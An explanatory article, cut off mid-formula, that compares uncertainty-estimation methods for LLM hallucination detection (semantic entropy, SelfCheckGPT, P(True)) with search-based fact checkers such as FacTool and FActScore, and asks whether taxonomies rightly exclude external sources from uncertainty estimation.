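# Do hallucination detectors that consult external sources count as uncertainty estimation, and why does it matter for evaluation?

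## What do uncertainty estimation and external fact checking measure?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the more likely ones. The resulting text is usually fluent but sometimes false. Researchers call false or unsupported output hallucination and have built many detectors that try to find it automatically.

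Some hallucination detectors use only information from the model that gave the answer, which can be its probabilities, the values inside its network, or further answers to the same question. This is called uncertainty estimation (UE), or sometimes uncertainty quantification. Other detectors fetch text from the web or an encyclopedia and compare the answer with it, which is ordinary fact checking.

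One false claim can illustrate both uncertainty estimation and external fact checking. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. One biography gave 25 November 2023 as the date Glover Teixeira, a Brazilian-born mixed martial artist, became an American citizen, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. Suppose someone asks a model what year Teixeira became a citizen, and it answers "2023". The error is real, but the probabilities and repeated answers that follow are illustrative.

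### Factual errors and unfaithful ones

The word hallucination covers two faults. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with the world or nobody can verify it, from faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. Its example of a factual error is a model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. In its example of unfaithfulness, a model summarizes a paragraph that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in "mountain ranges". A reader can catch the Nile error by rereading the paragraph, but catching the telephone error requires knowing about Edison or looking him up.

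An answer can be factually wrong without being unfaithful to the text the user provided, and vice versa. If the user pastes in an article that wrongly dates Teixeira's citizenship to 2023, the answer "2023" is faithful to the article but false. The correct answer, "2020", would be unfaithful to it. In this section, "hallucination" means a factual error.

### Scores from the model alone

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) broadly defines an uncertainty estimation (UE) method as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which should be low when the answer is reliable. It sorts the methods into four families. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) also sorts them into four families and adds that some methods belong to more than one.

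**Token probability.** The oldest signal is the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the intuition with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has met Messi many times in its training text puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever word comes out is likely to be wrong. The usual summary for a whole answer is the length-normalised log-probability:

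$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here x is the question, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and each term is the log-probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the last being the year, the average is −0.41. If the year also had probability 0.9, the average would be −0.13, so the doubtful year lowers the score, though the three more likely tokens dilute the effect. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tried scoring a sentence by its least likely token. Dividing by L keeps long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also divides by L, and concedes that doing so has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

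Some detectors use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at every layer. SAPLMA trains a small classifier on hidden states from sentences labeled true or false, then uses it to rate new sentences. INSIDE works without labels by generating several answers to one question and measuring how widely their hidden states scatter. Both methods require access to the inside of the network, so Kang and colleagues could run them on Llama-3 8B, an open model, but not on GPT-4o-mini, which its maker offers only as an online service.

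Some detectors measure how well a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. The answers can differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write a passage about a person or concept with the randomness turned off, then 20 more from the same prompt with it on. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 others and averages the results into an inconsistency score. The researchers tried five ways of comparing. In one, a classifier estimates the probability that the new passage contradicts the sentence. In another, an LLM answers whether the passage supports the sentence, and "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later detector, includes a module that also resamples answers, but scores the words of an answer by how often they, or words close in meaning,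 appear in the samples.

Suppose five repeated answers about Teixeira are "2023", "In 2023", "He became a citizen in 2023", "2020" and "2021". Two of the five fail to support "2023", so the yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT gives that answer a score of 0.4. The true answer, "2020", would get a worse score of 0.8, because four of the five fail to support it.

Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, works on the same kind of sample. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Computed over exact wordings it misleads, because "2023" and "In 2023" count as different outcomes. The method therefore first groups the answers by meaning: two answers share a cluster if each implies the other, given the question. An LLM or a smaller classifier makes that judgement. The entropy then runs over the clusters c:

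$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

In the standard version the probability of a cluster comes from the token probabilities of the answers in it. Where those are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version, in which it is simply the cluster's share of the sampled answers. The five Teixeira answers form clusters of three, one and one, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

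$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322 = 0.95$$

For five answers, entropy over meanings ranges from 0, when all five mean the same thing, to ln 5 (about 1.61), when no two do. Entropy over the exact wordings would be at that maximum here, since all five strings differ. The 0.95 is a score for the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the model finally shows the user "2023" or "2020".

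Biographies need an extra step, because a resampled paragraph may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people, split the results into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. Both kinds of detector therefore break text into claims.

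In the simplest methods, the model judges the reliability of its own answer. For P(True), the model is given its answer and asked whether it is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". For verbalised confidence, the model instead writes its confidence as a number, say from 0 to 100. Kang and colleagues warn that such checks may inherit the model's biases.

All four families measure a property of the model that is only indirectly related to the truth, so they can miss a confident error. If all five answers had been 2023, the semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT's score would both have been 0, even though the date would still have been three years off. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target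 of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. Responses can also vary without any of them being false, when a question is ambiguous or has several good answers. The literature calls this aleatoric uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge.

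### Scores from outside evidence

Later fact checkers of this type most resemble two designs from 2023. One of them, *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023), describes a pipeline in which an LLM does the reading and writing and a search engine supplies the facts.

ChatGPT first breaks the text into claims of at most 15 words, each clearly stating one fact, and replaces pronouns with names so that each claim can be checked on its own. In a biography, "He became an American citizen in 2023" would turn into "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023". ChatGPT or GPT-4 then writes two search queries for the claim, perhaps "Glover Teixeira American citizenship date" and "When did Glover Teixeira become a US citizen". The program sends these to Google and keeps short extracts from answer boxes, knowledge panels and ordinary results. The LLM reads the claim alongside the extracts,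 reasons about whether they agree, and marks the claim true or false. If an extract gives the date as November 2020, the LLM should mark the claim false, however sure the answering model was of it.

FacTool uses different tools for different tasks. It checks arithmetic by running Python code and citations by looking up the title on Google Scholar. Its method for program code is closer to sampling for agreement than to looking anything up. An LLM writes three alternative solutions, FacTool runs them on test inputs, and the majority output serves as the reference.

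FActScore started as a way to grade whole systems, and its definition is a fraction. For an answer y that breaks down into a list A of atomic facts, each a short sentence with one piece of information, and for a knowledge source C:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A}$$

A system's score is the average of f over the prompts it answered. Min and colleagues applied this to biographies of 183 people, with English Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators corrected a machine-generated list of atomic facts, and others marked each relevant fact as supported or not. This was expensive, at about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages, places them before the atomic fact, adds "True or False?", and compares the probabilities that an LLM assigns to "True" and "False". The passages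 come from a snapshot of Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023, according to *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), which reuses the code.

Min and colleagues also asked the True-or-False question without any passages, a version they describe as close to the method now known as P(True). The retrieval version uses nearly the same prompt and produces the same type of output, but adds evidence from the retrieved passages.

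*FActScore* deliberately uses "supported", a narrower word than "true". Because sources conflict, it judges a statement relative to a source that readers trust. In one case, Wikipedia itself was at fault. A table showed that the director of *Kick* had won a single debut award for the film, but the running text mentioned various awards, and the generated biography repeated the text. The fraction of supported statements also ignores omissions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, notes that the score essentially measures precision, so a system that writes three safe facts can score higher than one that writes thirty with a few errors.

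*FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) describes an interactive tool that still uses the same sequence of steps, from atomic claims to queries, web evidence and a judgement. It shows the user a separate verdict for each piece of evidence.

An external detector therefore measures whether a particular LLM classifies a claim as supported by the extracts it is given. Every stage can go wrong. The search may miss the relevant page, and the LLM may misjudge the claim even when the evidence is good. Chern and colleagues report that FacTool with GPT-4 misjudged the claim "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn" although the extracts were sufficient, and that it had trouble with a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre because some sources gave 1.326.

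### How researchers grade the scores

Researchers test a detector by labeling answers right or wrong and checking whether the wrong ones get higher uncertainty scores. The five answers below are listed with the semantic entropy of each question, computed from five samples per question.

| Answer | Sizes of the meaning clusters | Semantic entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Teixeira, "2023") | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | wrong |
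| B | 3, 2 | 0.67 | right |
| C | 4, 1 | 0.50 | wrong |
| D | 5 | 0.00 | right |
| E | 5 | 0.00 | right |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if wrong answer A scores above right answers B, D and E, and wrong answer C scores above D and E but below B, then five of the six pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

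The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much accuracy a user would gain by discarding the most doubtful answers. It compares three curves of accuracy against the share of answers discarded: one for the detector, one for an oracle that discards every wrong answer first, and one for random discarding.

$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{detector} - AUC_{random}}{AUC_{oracle} - AUC_{random}}$$

AUC is the area under each curve. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), an early source for the measure in language tasks, a value of 1 is optimal, 0 is random and a negative value is "perverse", meaning the scores are higher for accurate outputs than for errors.

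On the five answers, accuracy starts at 0.60. Discarding answers one at a time in order of entropy moves it to 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, while the oracle gets 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. Random discarding leaves it at 0.60 on average. The gains over random add up to 1.02 for the detector and 1.35 for the oracle, so the PRR is about 0.75. The PRR depends heavily on how many rejections are counted. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first half, reasoning that discarding more is impractical in most applications. Stopping after two discards here cuts the PRR to 0.39, even though the scores are the same. Unlike AUROC, PRR also accepts graded quality, such as a translation score, in place of a right-or-wrong label. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses PRR as its primary metric.

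Both measures need only a score and a label for each answer, so they can also be used to evaluate a fact checker. Suppose a fact checker flags answer A as false and passes the other four, including C, which is also wrong. A ranks above all three right answers and C ties with them, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75, which could be listed beside semantic entropy's 0.83. Kang and colleagues include GoogleSearchCheck, a search-based check they credit to Chern and colleagues, in their results for UE methods, although their own text distinguishes UE from detectors that depend on the internet. A benchmark can rank both kinds of method in one list, but the entropy of 0.95 describes how much one model's answers about Teixeira vary, while the verdict "false" describes how a sentence about him compares with a page that someone else wrote.

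## Who excludes external sources, and in what words?

Bakman and colleagues, who tested 19 uncertainty estimation methods, state the rule most plainly, in an appendix. They write that an uncertainty method "should rely on the model itself", and that it may use the model's internals, log probabilities and outputs. A detector that relies on the Internet or on external documents, they write, "does not fall within the category of uncertainty estimation". That sentence ends with a citation of FacTool, a pipeline that sends search queries to Google, apparently as an example of an excluded method rather than as authority for the rule.

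Their introduction lists fact checkers, tool-based detectors, collaboration between several LLMs, and UE as separate ways of finding hallucinations (factual errors, throughout this section), and calls UE particularly valuable because its methods need only the model. The appendix goes further and makes reliance on the model alone a requirement for a method to count as UE.

### The formal definition does not contain the rule

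Bakman and colleagues begin from the admission that UE for LLMs has no universally accepted definition. Some researchers derive their scores from the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but many working methods are heuristics that fit no such theory. The paper therefore adopts what it calls a "broad, practical definition":

$$U:\mathcal{V}^*\times\mathcal{V}^*\to\mathbb{R}$$

The vocabulary is V, and V* is the set of all possible token sequences. The first input is the question x and the second is the answer ŷ. For factual questions, a desirable U is one that maximises the probability

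$$\Pr\left(\hat{y}_1\text{ is right},\ \hat{y}_2\text{ is wrong},\ u_1<u_2\right)$$

Here the model answers two questions drawn at random from a dataset, and u₁ and u₂ are the scores that U gives to its answers ŷ₁ and ŷ₂. An answer is right if it is among those the dataset accepts. Ties aside, the expression equals the AUROC times a(1 − a), where a is the share of questions the model answers correctly, because a(1 − a) is the probability that the first answer is right and the second is wrong. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the maximum is 0.24.

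A fact checker meets this definition. Suppose a checker has a saved copy of Wikipedia. It receives the question about Glover Teixeira's citizenship and the answer "2023", finds his article, and returns 0.97 as the probability that the answer is false. It has turned two pieces of text into a number. The saved copy is not an input of U, but neither is the language model that semantic entropy needs to sample from. Both are fixed in advance as part of the function.

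A checker that searches the live web fits the definition slightly less well, because its score can change when the pages change. Strictly speaking, it would need the date as another input. Sampling methods have a similar problem, since five new answers to the same question may give a different entropy from the last five. A definition that accepts sampling methods despite this variation can hardly exclude web-based checkers because their scores vary.

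A function that looks up the answer key and returns 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one maximizes the expression above. Nobody would call that uncertainty estimation, yet the formula allows it. The exclusion in the appendix is therefore an added condition, which restricts what U may consult while computing the score.

The appendix adds that ŷ should be an answer the model itself sampled, not just any sequence of tokens. Bakman and colleagues say earlier definitions often overlook this point. This condition ties the score to a particular model, but it does not exclude fact checkers, which can also score sampled answers. The appendix also explicitly allows methods, such as semantic entropy, that give every answer to a question the same score.

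### Writing the model into the definition

One way of tightening the formula is to make the model an input. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, describe the aim of UE as measuring "the degree of doubt that a model exhibits with respect to its generations". Their score is

$$q=\mathcal{Q}(y,x,\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The words exclude more than the symbols do. A Wikipedia article may show that an answer is wrong, but it is not a doubt that the model exhibits. The formula, by contrast, allows Q to vary from method to method, and a designer could build a corpus into Q as easily as into U.

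The extra symbol suggests testing whether the score can change when the model changes but the question and answer stay the same. The token probabilities of "2023" will usually differ between two models, and so will the resampled answers, but the checker with the saved copy of Wikipedia returns 0.97 whichever model wrote the sentence.

The test is too strict, and the method that Duan and colleagues start from is a counterexample. It scores an answer by the hedging words in it. They compiled a table of 115 expressions from studies in psychology and decision science, each with a probability based on 336 human ratings on average. "Toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. The uncertainty of an answer is the mean of one minus these values, so an answer containing both expressions would score (0.50 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.26. The same text would get the same score if a different model had written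 it.

The table of ratings also comes from outside the model, so a literal reading of "external sources" might count against the method. But the table holds no information about Teixeira or any other subject of a claim, so it can help interpret the model's words but cannot show that they are false. In the appendix, "external sources" must therefore mean only evidence, which is text or tool output that a detector fetches to check the claim.

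### Kang and colleagues: a wider exclusion, loosely kept

The five researchers who wrote the survey by Kang and colleagues also worked on the paper with the appendix, but the survey separates UE from other methods differently. They write that other detection strategies often depend on "external resources such as the internet or secondary models for cross-checking", while UE assesses the model's confidence internally. This counts secondary models as external, along with the internet. The appendix does not mention secondary models, although the introduction to the same paper lists collaboration between LLMs separately from UE. The word "often" makes the survey's sentence a description of the rival approaches rather than a test that a method has to pass. Whether a second model should count as external is a borderline case with difficulties of its own.

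Kang and colleagues do not draw the boundary of UE consistently in their survey. Their introduction lists "LLM-as-a-judge" as an approach alongside UE and cites cross-examination under it. In cross-examination, an examiner LLM questions an examinee LLM about a claim over several turns and looks for contradictions. Their overview of UE methods also includes cross-examination, under both self-checking and output consistency, although they describe the examiner and the examinee as separate LLMs. The results table, headed as a comparison of UE methods, includes the Google-based check and a multi-LLM collaboration method that the introduction also cites under LLM-as-a-judge.

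The results table probably comes from the paper that introduces the software library Kang and colleagues used for their experiments. That paper has a table with the same figures under a different heading.

### "Truth methods" as the wider category

Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025) present *TruthTorchLM*, an open-source Python library with more than 30 detectors, which they call "truth methods". A truth method estimates whether an LLM's response to a question is true by assigning it a score, the "truth value", after it is written. All the methods share an interface that takes information from the generation step, such as the tokens and the model itself, and returns the score. This description does not restrict what else the code may consult to compute the score.

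The paper nonetheless separates UE from other truth methods. It classifies these methods by four properties, the first of which is whether they use external context. It contrasts checking against supporting documents with UE, which relies "solely on the model's output probabilities or internal states". The other properties are whether a method needs training of its own, how much access to the model it requires, and whether it needs several sampled answers. Two of the 18 methods in the paper's overview use documents: MiniCheck, which compares a claim with a document, and FacTool's GoogleSearchCheck. The overview lists GoogleSearchCheck and verbalised confidence as differing only in the use of documents.

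Five of the people behind this library also wrote the paper with the exclusion rule. The library and the rule can be consistent, because "truth method" names a larger class that, according to Yaldiz and colleagues, includes uncertainty-based techniques. A search-based check can therefore be a truth method without being UE. Only the later survey is inconsistent, because it puts the same rows and figures under the narrower name.

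The library's wording for UE has another weakness, which is that it mentions only output probabilities and internal states, while the appendix expressly allows methods to use the text of the answers. Read literally, this wording excludes verbalised confidence and every method that compares sampled answers as plain text. Yaldiz and colleagues describe their library as broader than LM-Polygraph, another library that covers only uncertainty-based methods, because theirs adds supervised, document-based and multi-LLM approaches. That contrast would put supervised methods outside UE too, but the paper with the appendix counts two of them, SAPLMA and LARS, among its 19 UE methods.

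### Where other taxonomies draw the line

In their survey of hallucination detection, Huang and colleagues divide the detection of factual errors into fact checking and UE, and describe UE as an approach for settings without retrieval. This agrees with the appendix. But they further divide fact checking into external retrieval and "internal checking", where an LLM verifies statements from its own knowledge. One example of internal checking is chain-of-verification, in which the LLM drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them from memory, and compares those answers with the draft. Huang and colleagues also count P(True) as internal checking, although Bakman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both class it as UE.

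The two schemes use different criteria. Huang and colleagues count any procedure that judges whether a statement is true as fact checking, whatever sources it uses. The appendix classifies procedures only by their sources. P(True) judges a statement using only the model, so it is fact checking under the first scheme and uncertainty estimation under the second. Huang and colleagues do not seem entirely settled on this, since they also cite the paper that introduced P(True) under uncertainty estimation, as an example of probing a model's uncertainty through prompts.

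Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani (2025), in *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, classify methods by their access to the model. They use UE to mean analysing the model's internal states, as SAPLMA does. Methods that check text against an encyclopedia or database, such as FActScore, form a separate class. They put SelfCheckGPT in another class, "zero-resource and black-box", because it needs neither outside knowledge nor access to the model's internal states. But SelfCheckGPT measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree, which most of the other schemes would count as a sign of uncertainty, and Huang and colleagues list the method under UE.

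The detector that Ceccarelli and colleagues then build does not fit their own classes. It searches Google, takes the text of the first result, puts the relevant extracts in the prompt, and has an LLM write five answers. SelfCheckGPT compares the response under test with these five answers instead of with answers generated without sources. The detector still compares samples, but it is no longer zero-resource, and under the rule in the appendix it no longer counts as UE, because it retrieves documents to compute its score.

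*A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026), which covers 50 studies selected from 748, also makes access to the model its main technical division. Sixteen of the methods need the model's internals or token probabilities, and none of these retrieves anything. The other 34 work from the output, and 11 of them check it against external knowledge. The review applies the label "uncertainty estimation" only to a small group among the remaining methods. It puts a variant of semantic entropy under token probabilities, INSIDE under internal states, and methods that ask the same question repeatedly and look for disagreement under LLM-as-a-judge. Much of what the appendix would call UE is therefore spread over several branches of the review, mostly under other names.

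This table compares five of the schemes. Entries in parentheses are inferred from a scheme's wording because the scheme itself does not classify the method.

| Scheme | FacTool's search check | P(True) | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakman and colleagues | outside UE | UE | UE | (UE) | (unclear) |
| Kang and colleagues | fact verification in the introduction, UE in the results | UE | UE | (UE) | LLM-as-a-judge in the introduction, UE in the overview |
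| Yaldiz and colleagues | truth method with documents | truth method without documents | truth method without documents | (truth method without documents) | truth method without documents |
| Huang and colleagues | fact checking, external | fact checking, internal | (UE) | UE | UE |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | (knowledge retrieval) | (no clear place) | UE | zero-resource and black-box | (zero-resource and black-box) |

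Every scheme has a way to separate the search-based check from uncertainty estimation (UE). The only contrary classification is in a results table, and it conflicts with the same paper's introduction. Most of the disagreement concerns detectors that fetch no evidence. Results reported for "uncertainty estimation" therefore probably exclude web search, but readers can't tell from the term alone whether SelfCheckGPT or P(True) was in the comparison.

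## Do the arguments for exclusion hold?

Three reasons could justify excluding fact checkers from uncertainty estimation (UE). First, uncertainty may by definition belong to whoever is uncertain, so a report about the world would not count. Second, a system may need the score before it has searched for anything. Third, some questions have no source to consult. All three reasons have some force, but none alone justifies the rule in Bakman and colleagues' appendix. Critics also object that a score computed without reference to the facts misses the most dangerous errors. As before, hallucination means a factual error.

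### Whose uncertainty is it?

In Bayesian statistics, a probability describes what someone should believe given the information they have. Kang and colleagues apply this to a neural network with weights w (its parameters) and training data D. The data leave many settings of the weights plausible, and the posterior p(w | D) gives the probability of each. Averaging the predictions of all these settings gives the predictive distribution for the answer y to a question x:

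$$p(y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D)}\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]$$

The entropy of this distribution is the total uncertainty, and it has two parts:

$$H\big(p(y\mid x,D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D)}\big[H\big(p(y\mid x,w)\big)\big]+I(y;w\mid x,D)$$

The expected entropy is the aleatoric part, the spread in answers that would remain if someone knew the weights exactly. The mutual information I between the answer and the weights is the epistemic part, which is large when plausible settings of the weights give answers very different probabilities.

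Suppose two equally plausible settings disagree about the year Glover Teixeira became a citizen. One gives 2020 a probability of 0.9 and 2023 a probability of 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each year, with an entropy of 0.693. Each setting alone has an entropy of 0.325, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic.

Every quantity here comes from the learner's own data and assumptions. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the posterior as the learner's epistemic state, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) calls it a subjective belief about a supposedly objective truth. On this account, an encyclopedia article about Teixeira can affect a model's uncertainty only if it is part of the model's data.

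An invented example shows what changes when the article arrives. A model gives a person's birth year and puts a probability of 0.9 on it. A fact checker then retrieves a page with a different year. Such a page turns up with probability 0.02 if the model's year is right, since some pages contain mistakes, and with probability 0.6 if it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{page})=\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.6}=\frac{0.018}{0.078}\approx0.23$$

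Both figures are right, because 0.9 is based on the model's answer alone and 0.23 also takes the contradicting page into account. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 900 of 1,000 such claims are true and 100 are false. Contradicting pages turn up for 18 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones, so 18 of the 78 contradicted claims, or 23%, are true.

The page also increases uncertainty about the claim, raising the entropy over true and false from 0.325 to 0.540. Evidence still reduces uncertainty on average, and here the entropy falls to 0.207 when averaged over claims with and without a contradicting page.

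The argument from meaning is therefore partly right. If a fact checker returns 0.77 as the probability that the year is wrong, that number does not describe the model's state when it wrote the answer, and reporting it as the model's uncertainty would mislead readers. But the definition only makes uncertainty relative to some body of information, which can extend beyond the training data. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) treats epistemic uncertainty as missing data and measures uncertainty as the entropy of future answers given current information. A retrieved page adds to that information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) starts from someone acting with imperfect knowledge of the truth. For an editor who has the retrieved page and is deciding whether to print the birth year, the relevant probability that the year is correct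 is 0.23.

The Bayesian definition is also difficult for UE methods to meet. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of UE methods by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), notes that a posterior over an LLM's weights is hard to approximate because the weights are extremely numerous and often inaccessible. Semantic entropy instead draws several answers from one fixed set of weights. According to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, fixing one hypothesis essentially removes the epistemic part. Strictly, then, the semantic entropy of 0.95 for the Teixeira question would be aleatoric, although Kang and colleagues tie hallucination to epistemic uncertainty. A defender of exclusion can answer that semantic entropy is at least computed from the right model, but that criterion is looser than the Bayesian formula.

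A real model also might not move from 0.9 to 0.23 after reading the page. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that standard uncertainty estimation methods may fail to raise their uncertainty scores when retrieved evidence conflicts with the model's answer.

### Deciding whether to search

A question-answering system can save time and money by searching only when the model is likely to fail on its own. This approach, called adaptive retrieval, needs a score before the search, so it cannot use a fact checker that has to search to produce one.

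In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 ways of deciding whether to search: 27 UE methods and eight recently published pipelines. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with 500 questions from each of six datasets. For each UE method, they trained a classifier to predict from its scores whether the model could answer unaided. The system searched Wikipedia only if the classifier predicted failure. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.

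The table shows the share of right answers, with the average number of searches per question in parentheses. Lex-Similarity, one of the better UE methods, samples several answers and measures how similar they are. The last column shows the pipeline with the most right answers on each dataset. Questions in the last three datasets require several facts to answer.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Lex-Similarity | Best pipeline |
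|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.512 (0.58) | 0.496 (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.318 (0.96) | 0.298 (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.646 (0.22) | 0.666 (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.376 (0.97) | 0.456 (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.410 (0.95) | 0.438 (3.45) |
| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.100 (1.00) | 0.140 (3.63) |

The strongest evidence for the argument comes from TriviaQA. Searching for every question gave worse answers than never searching, and using Lex-Similarity to decide when to search gave better answers than either, with 22 searches per 100 questions. On Natural Questions, Lex-Similarity skipped 42% of the searches. On the other four datasets, it led to a search for at least 95% of the questions, so it made almost no difference to when the system searched. Where questions needed several facts, the pipelines that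 searched repeatedly did better. Some of the gains are also small. The increase from 0.496 to 0.512 on Natural Questions is eight questions out of 500.

The pipelines use more compute. On TriviaQA, DRAGIN, which watches token probabilities as the model writes, called the model 4.1 times per question. One version of Rowen, which compares answers across languages and across models, called it 53.4 times. Moskvoretskii and colleagues put the UE methods at two calls or fewer. But their count for the UE methods is always about one plus the number of searches, so it seems to leave out the extra answers that Lex-Similarity has to sample.

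They also measured how well each signal separates the questions the model can answer unaided from those it can't. Lex-Similarity had an AUROC of 0.63 on Natural Questions and 0.74 on TriviaQA. DRAGIN scored 0.52 on TriviaQA, barely above chance, even though it answered the most questions correctly there. A system can evidently do well with a poor uncertainty signal if it searches often enough.

Signals other than the model's uncertainty can also trigger a search. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) tests a system that can search while reasoning. Triggering searches at random cut its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 8.5%, while removing the model's stated confidence from the trigger lowered it by only 2.8%. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) reports that on TriviaQA the five most useful features for deciding whether to search all measured the model's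 uncertainty, but that question type and the relevance of the context became more important on complex questions. Features that do not depend on the answering model, such as the popularity of the people and places in the question, often correlated strongly with uncertainty and could substitute for it.

The argument that a score is needed before searching holds only for adaptive retrieval. A user who wants to flag doubtful sentences in a finished answer can wait for a search. Even in adaptive retrieval, a checker could use a saved copy of Wikipedia to decide which claims justify a slower search of the live web. The argument therefore supports a category for scores available before a given search, which would include some detectors that use external sources.

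### When there is nothing to look up

A model-only detector returns a number even when a search can't check the answer, as with a company's internal figures or what was said at a meeting that left no minutes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, count this independence from outside knowledge among the advantages of their method, and add that retrieval brings complexity and delay. Their detector samples ten answers, takes a hidden state vector from the network's middle layer for each, and estimates how many distinct directions the vectors point in. Across three models and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.86.

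Those results come from questions with known answers, which the researchers needed to label the output. When nobody has recorded the answer, the detector still produces a score, but no one can check whether it separates true from false. Users would also have to set the cut-off between "accept" and "flag" using other questions. Bakman and colleagues tested the effect of this by choosing cut-offs for Llama-3-8B that were meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then comparing that target with the share actually caught on TriviaQA. The average gap for P(True) was 3.5 percentage points when the cut-offs came from other TriviaQA questions and 25.5 points when they came from school mathematics problems. Semantic entropy was less affected, with gaps of 3.5 and 7.3 points.

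Recent events are also a doubtful case for the argument. Wang and colleagues concede that hallucinations also occur at low uncertainty when a model's knowledge is wrong or outdated. A model trained before an election may name the previous office-holder every time. For a few hours after the election, there may be no page to consult, but the model's consistency wouldn't reveal the error either. For private information, a company can point a fact checker at its own database.

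Whether a method can be used in a given case does not determine what it measures. Bakman and colleagues count hidden-state detectors as UE even though they cannot run on GPT-4o-mini. By the same reasoning, a fact checker's failure on unpublished matters is not a reason to exclude it from UE.

### Confident errors

The most direct criticism of model-only scores comes from a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that mainstream UE is a form of unsupervised clustering. The methods sort a model's outputs into groups and measure how spread out the groups are, with no information about which group is right.

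This plainly describes semantic entropy. It also fits EigValLaplacian, another method that did well in the retrieval experiments. That method records the similarity of each pair of m sampled answers in a matrix W. D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of W, and the λs are the eigenvalues of L:

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2},\qquad U=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k)$$

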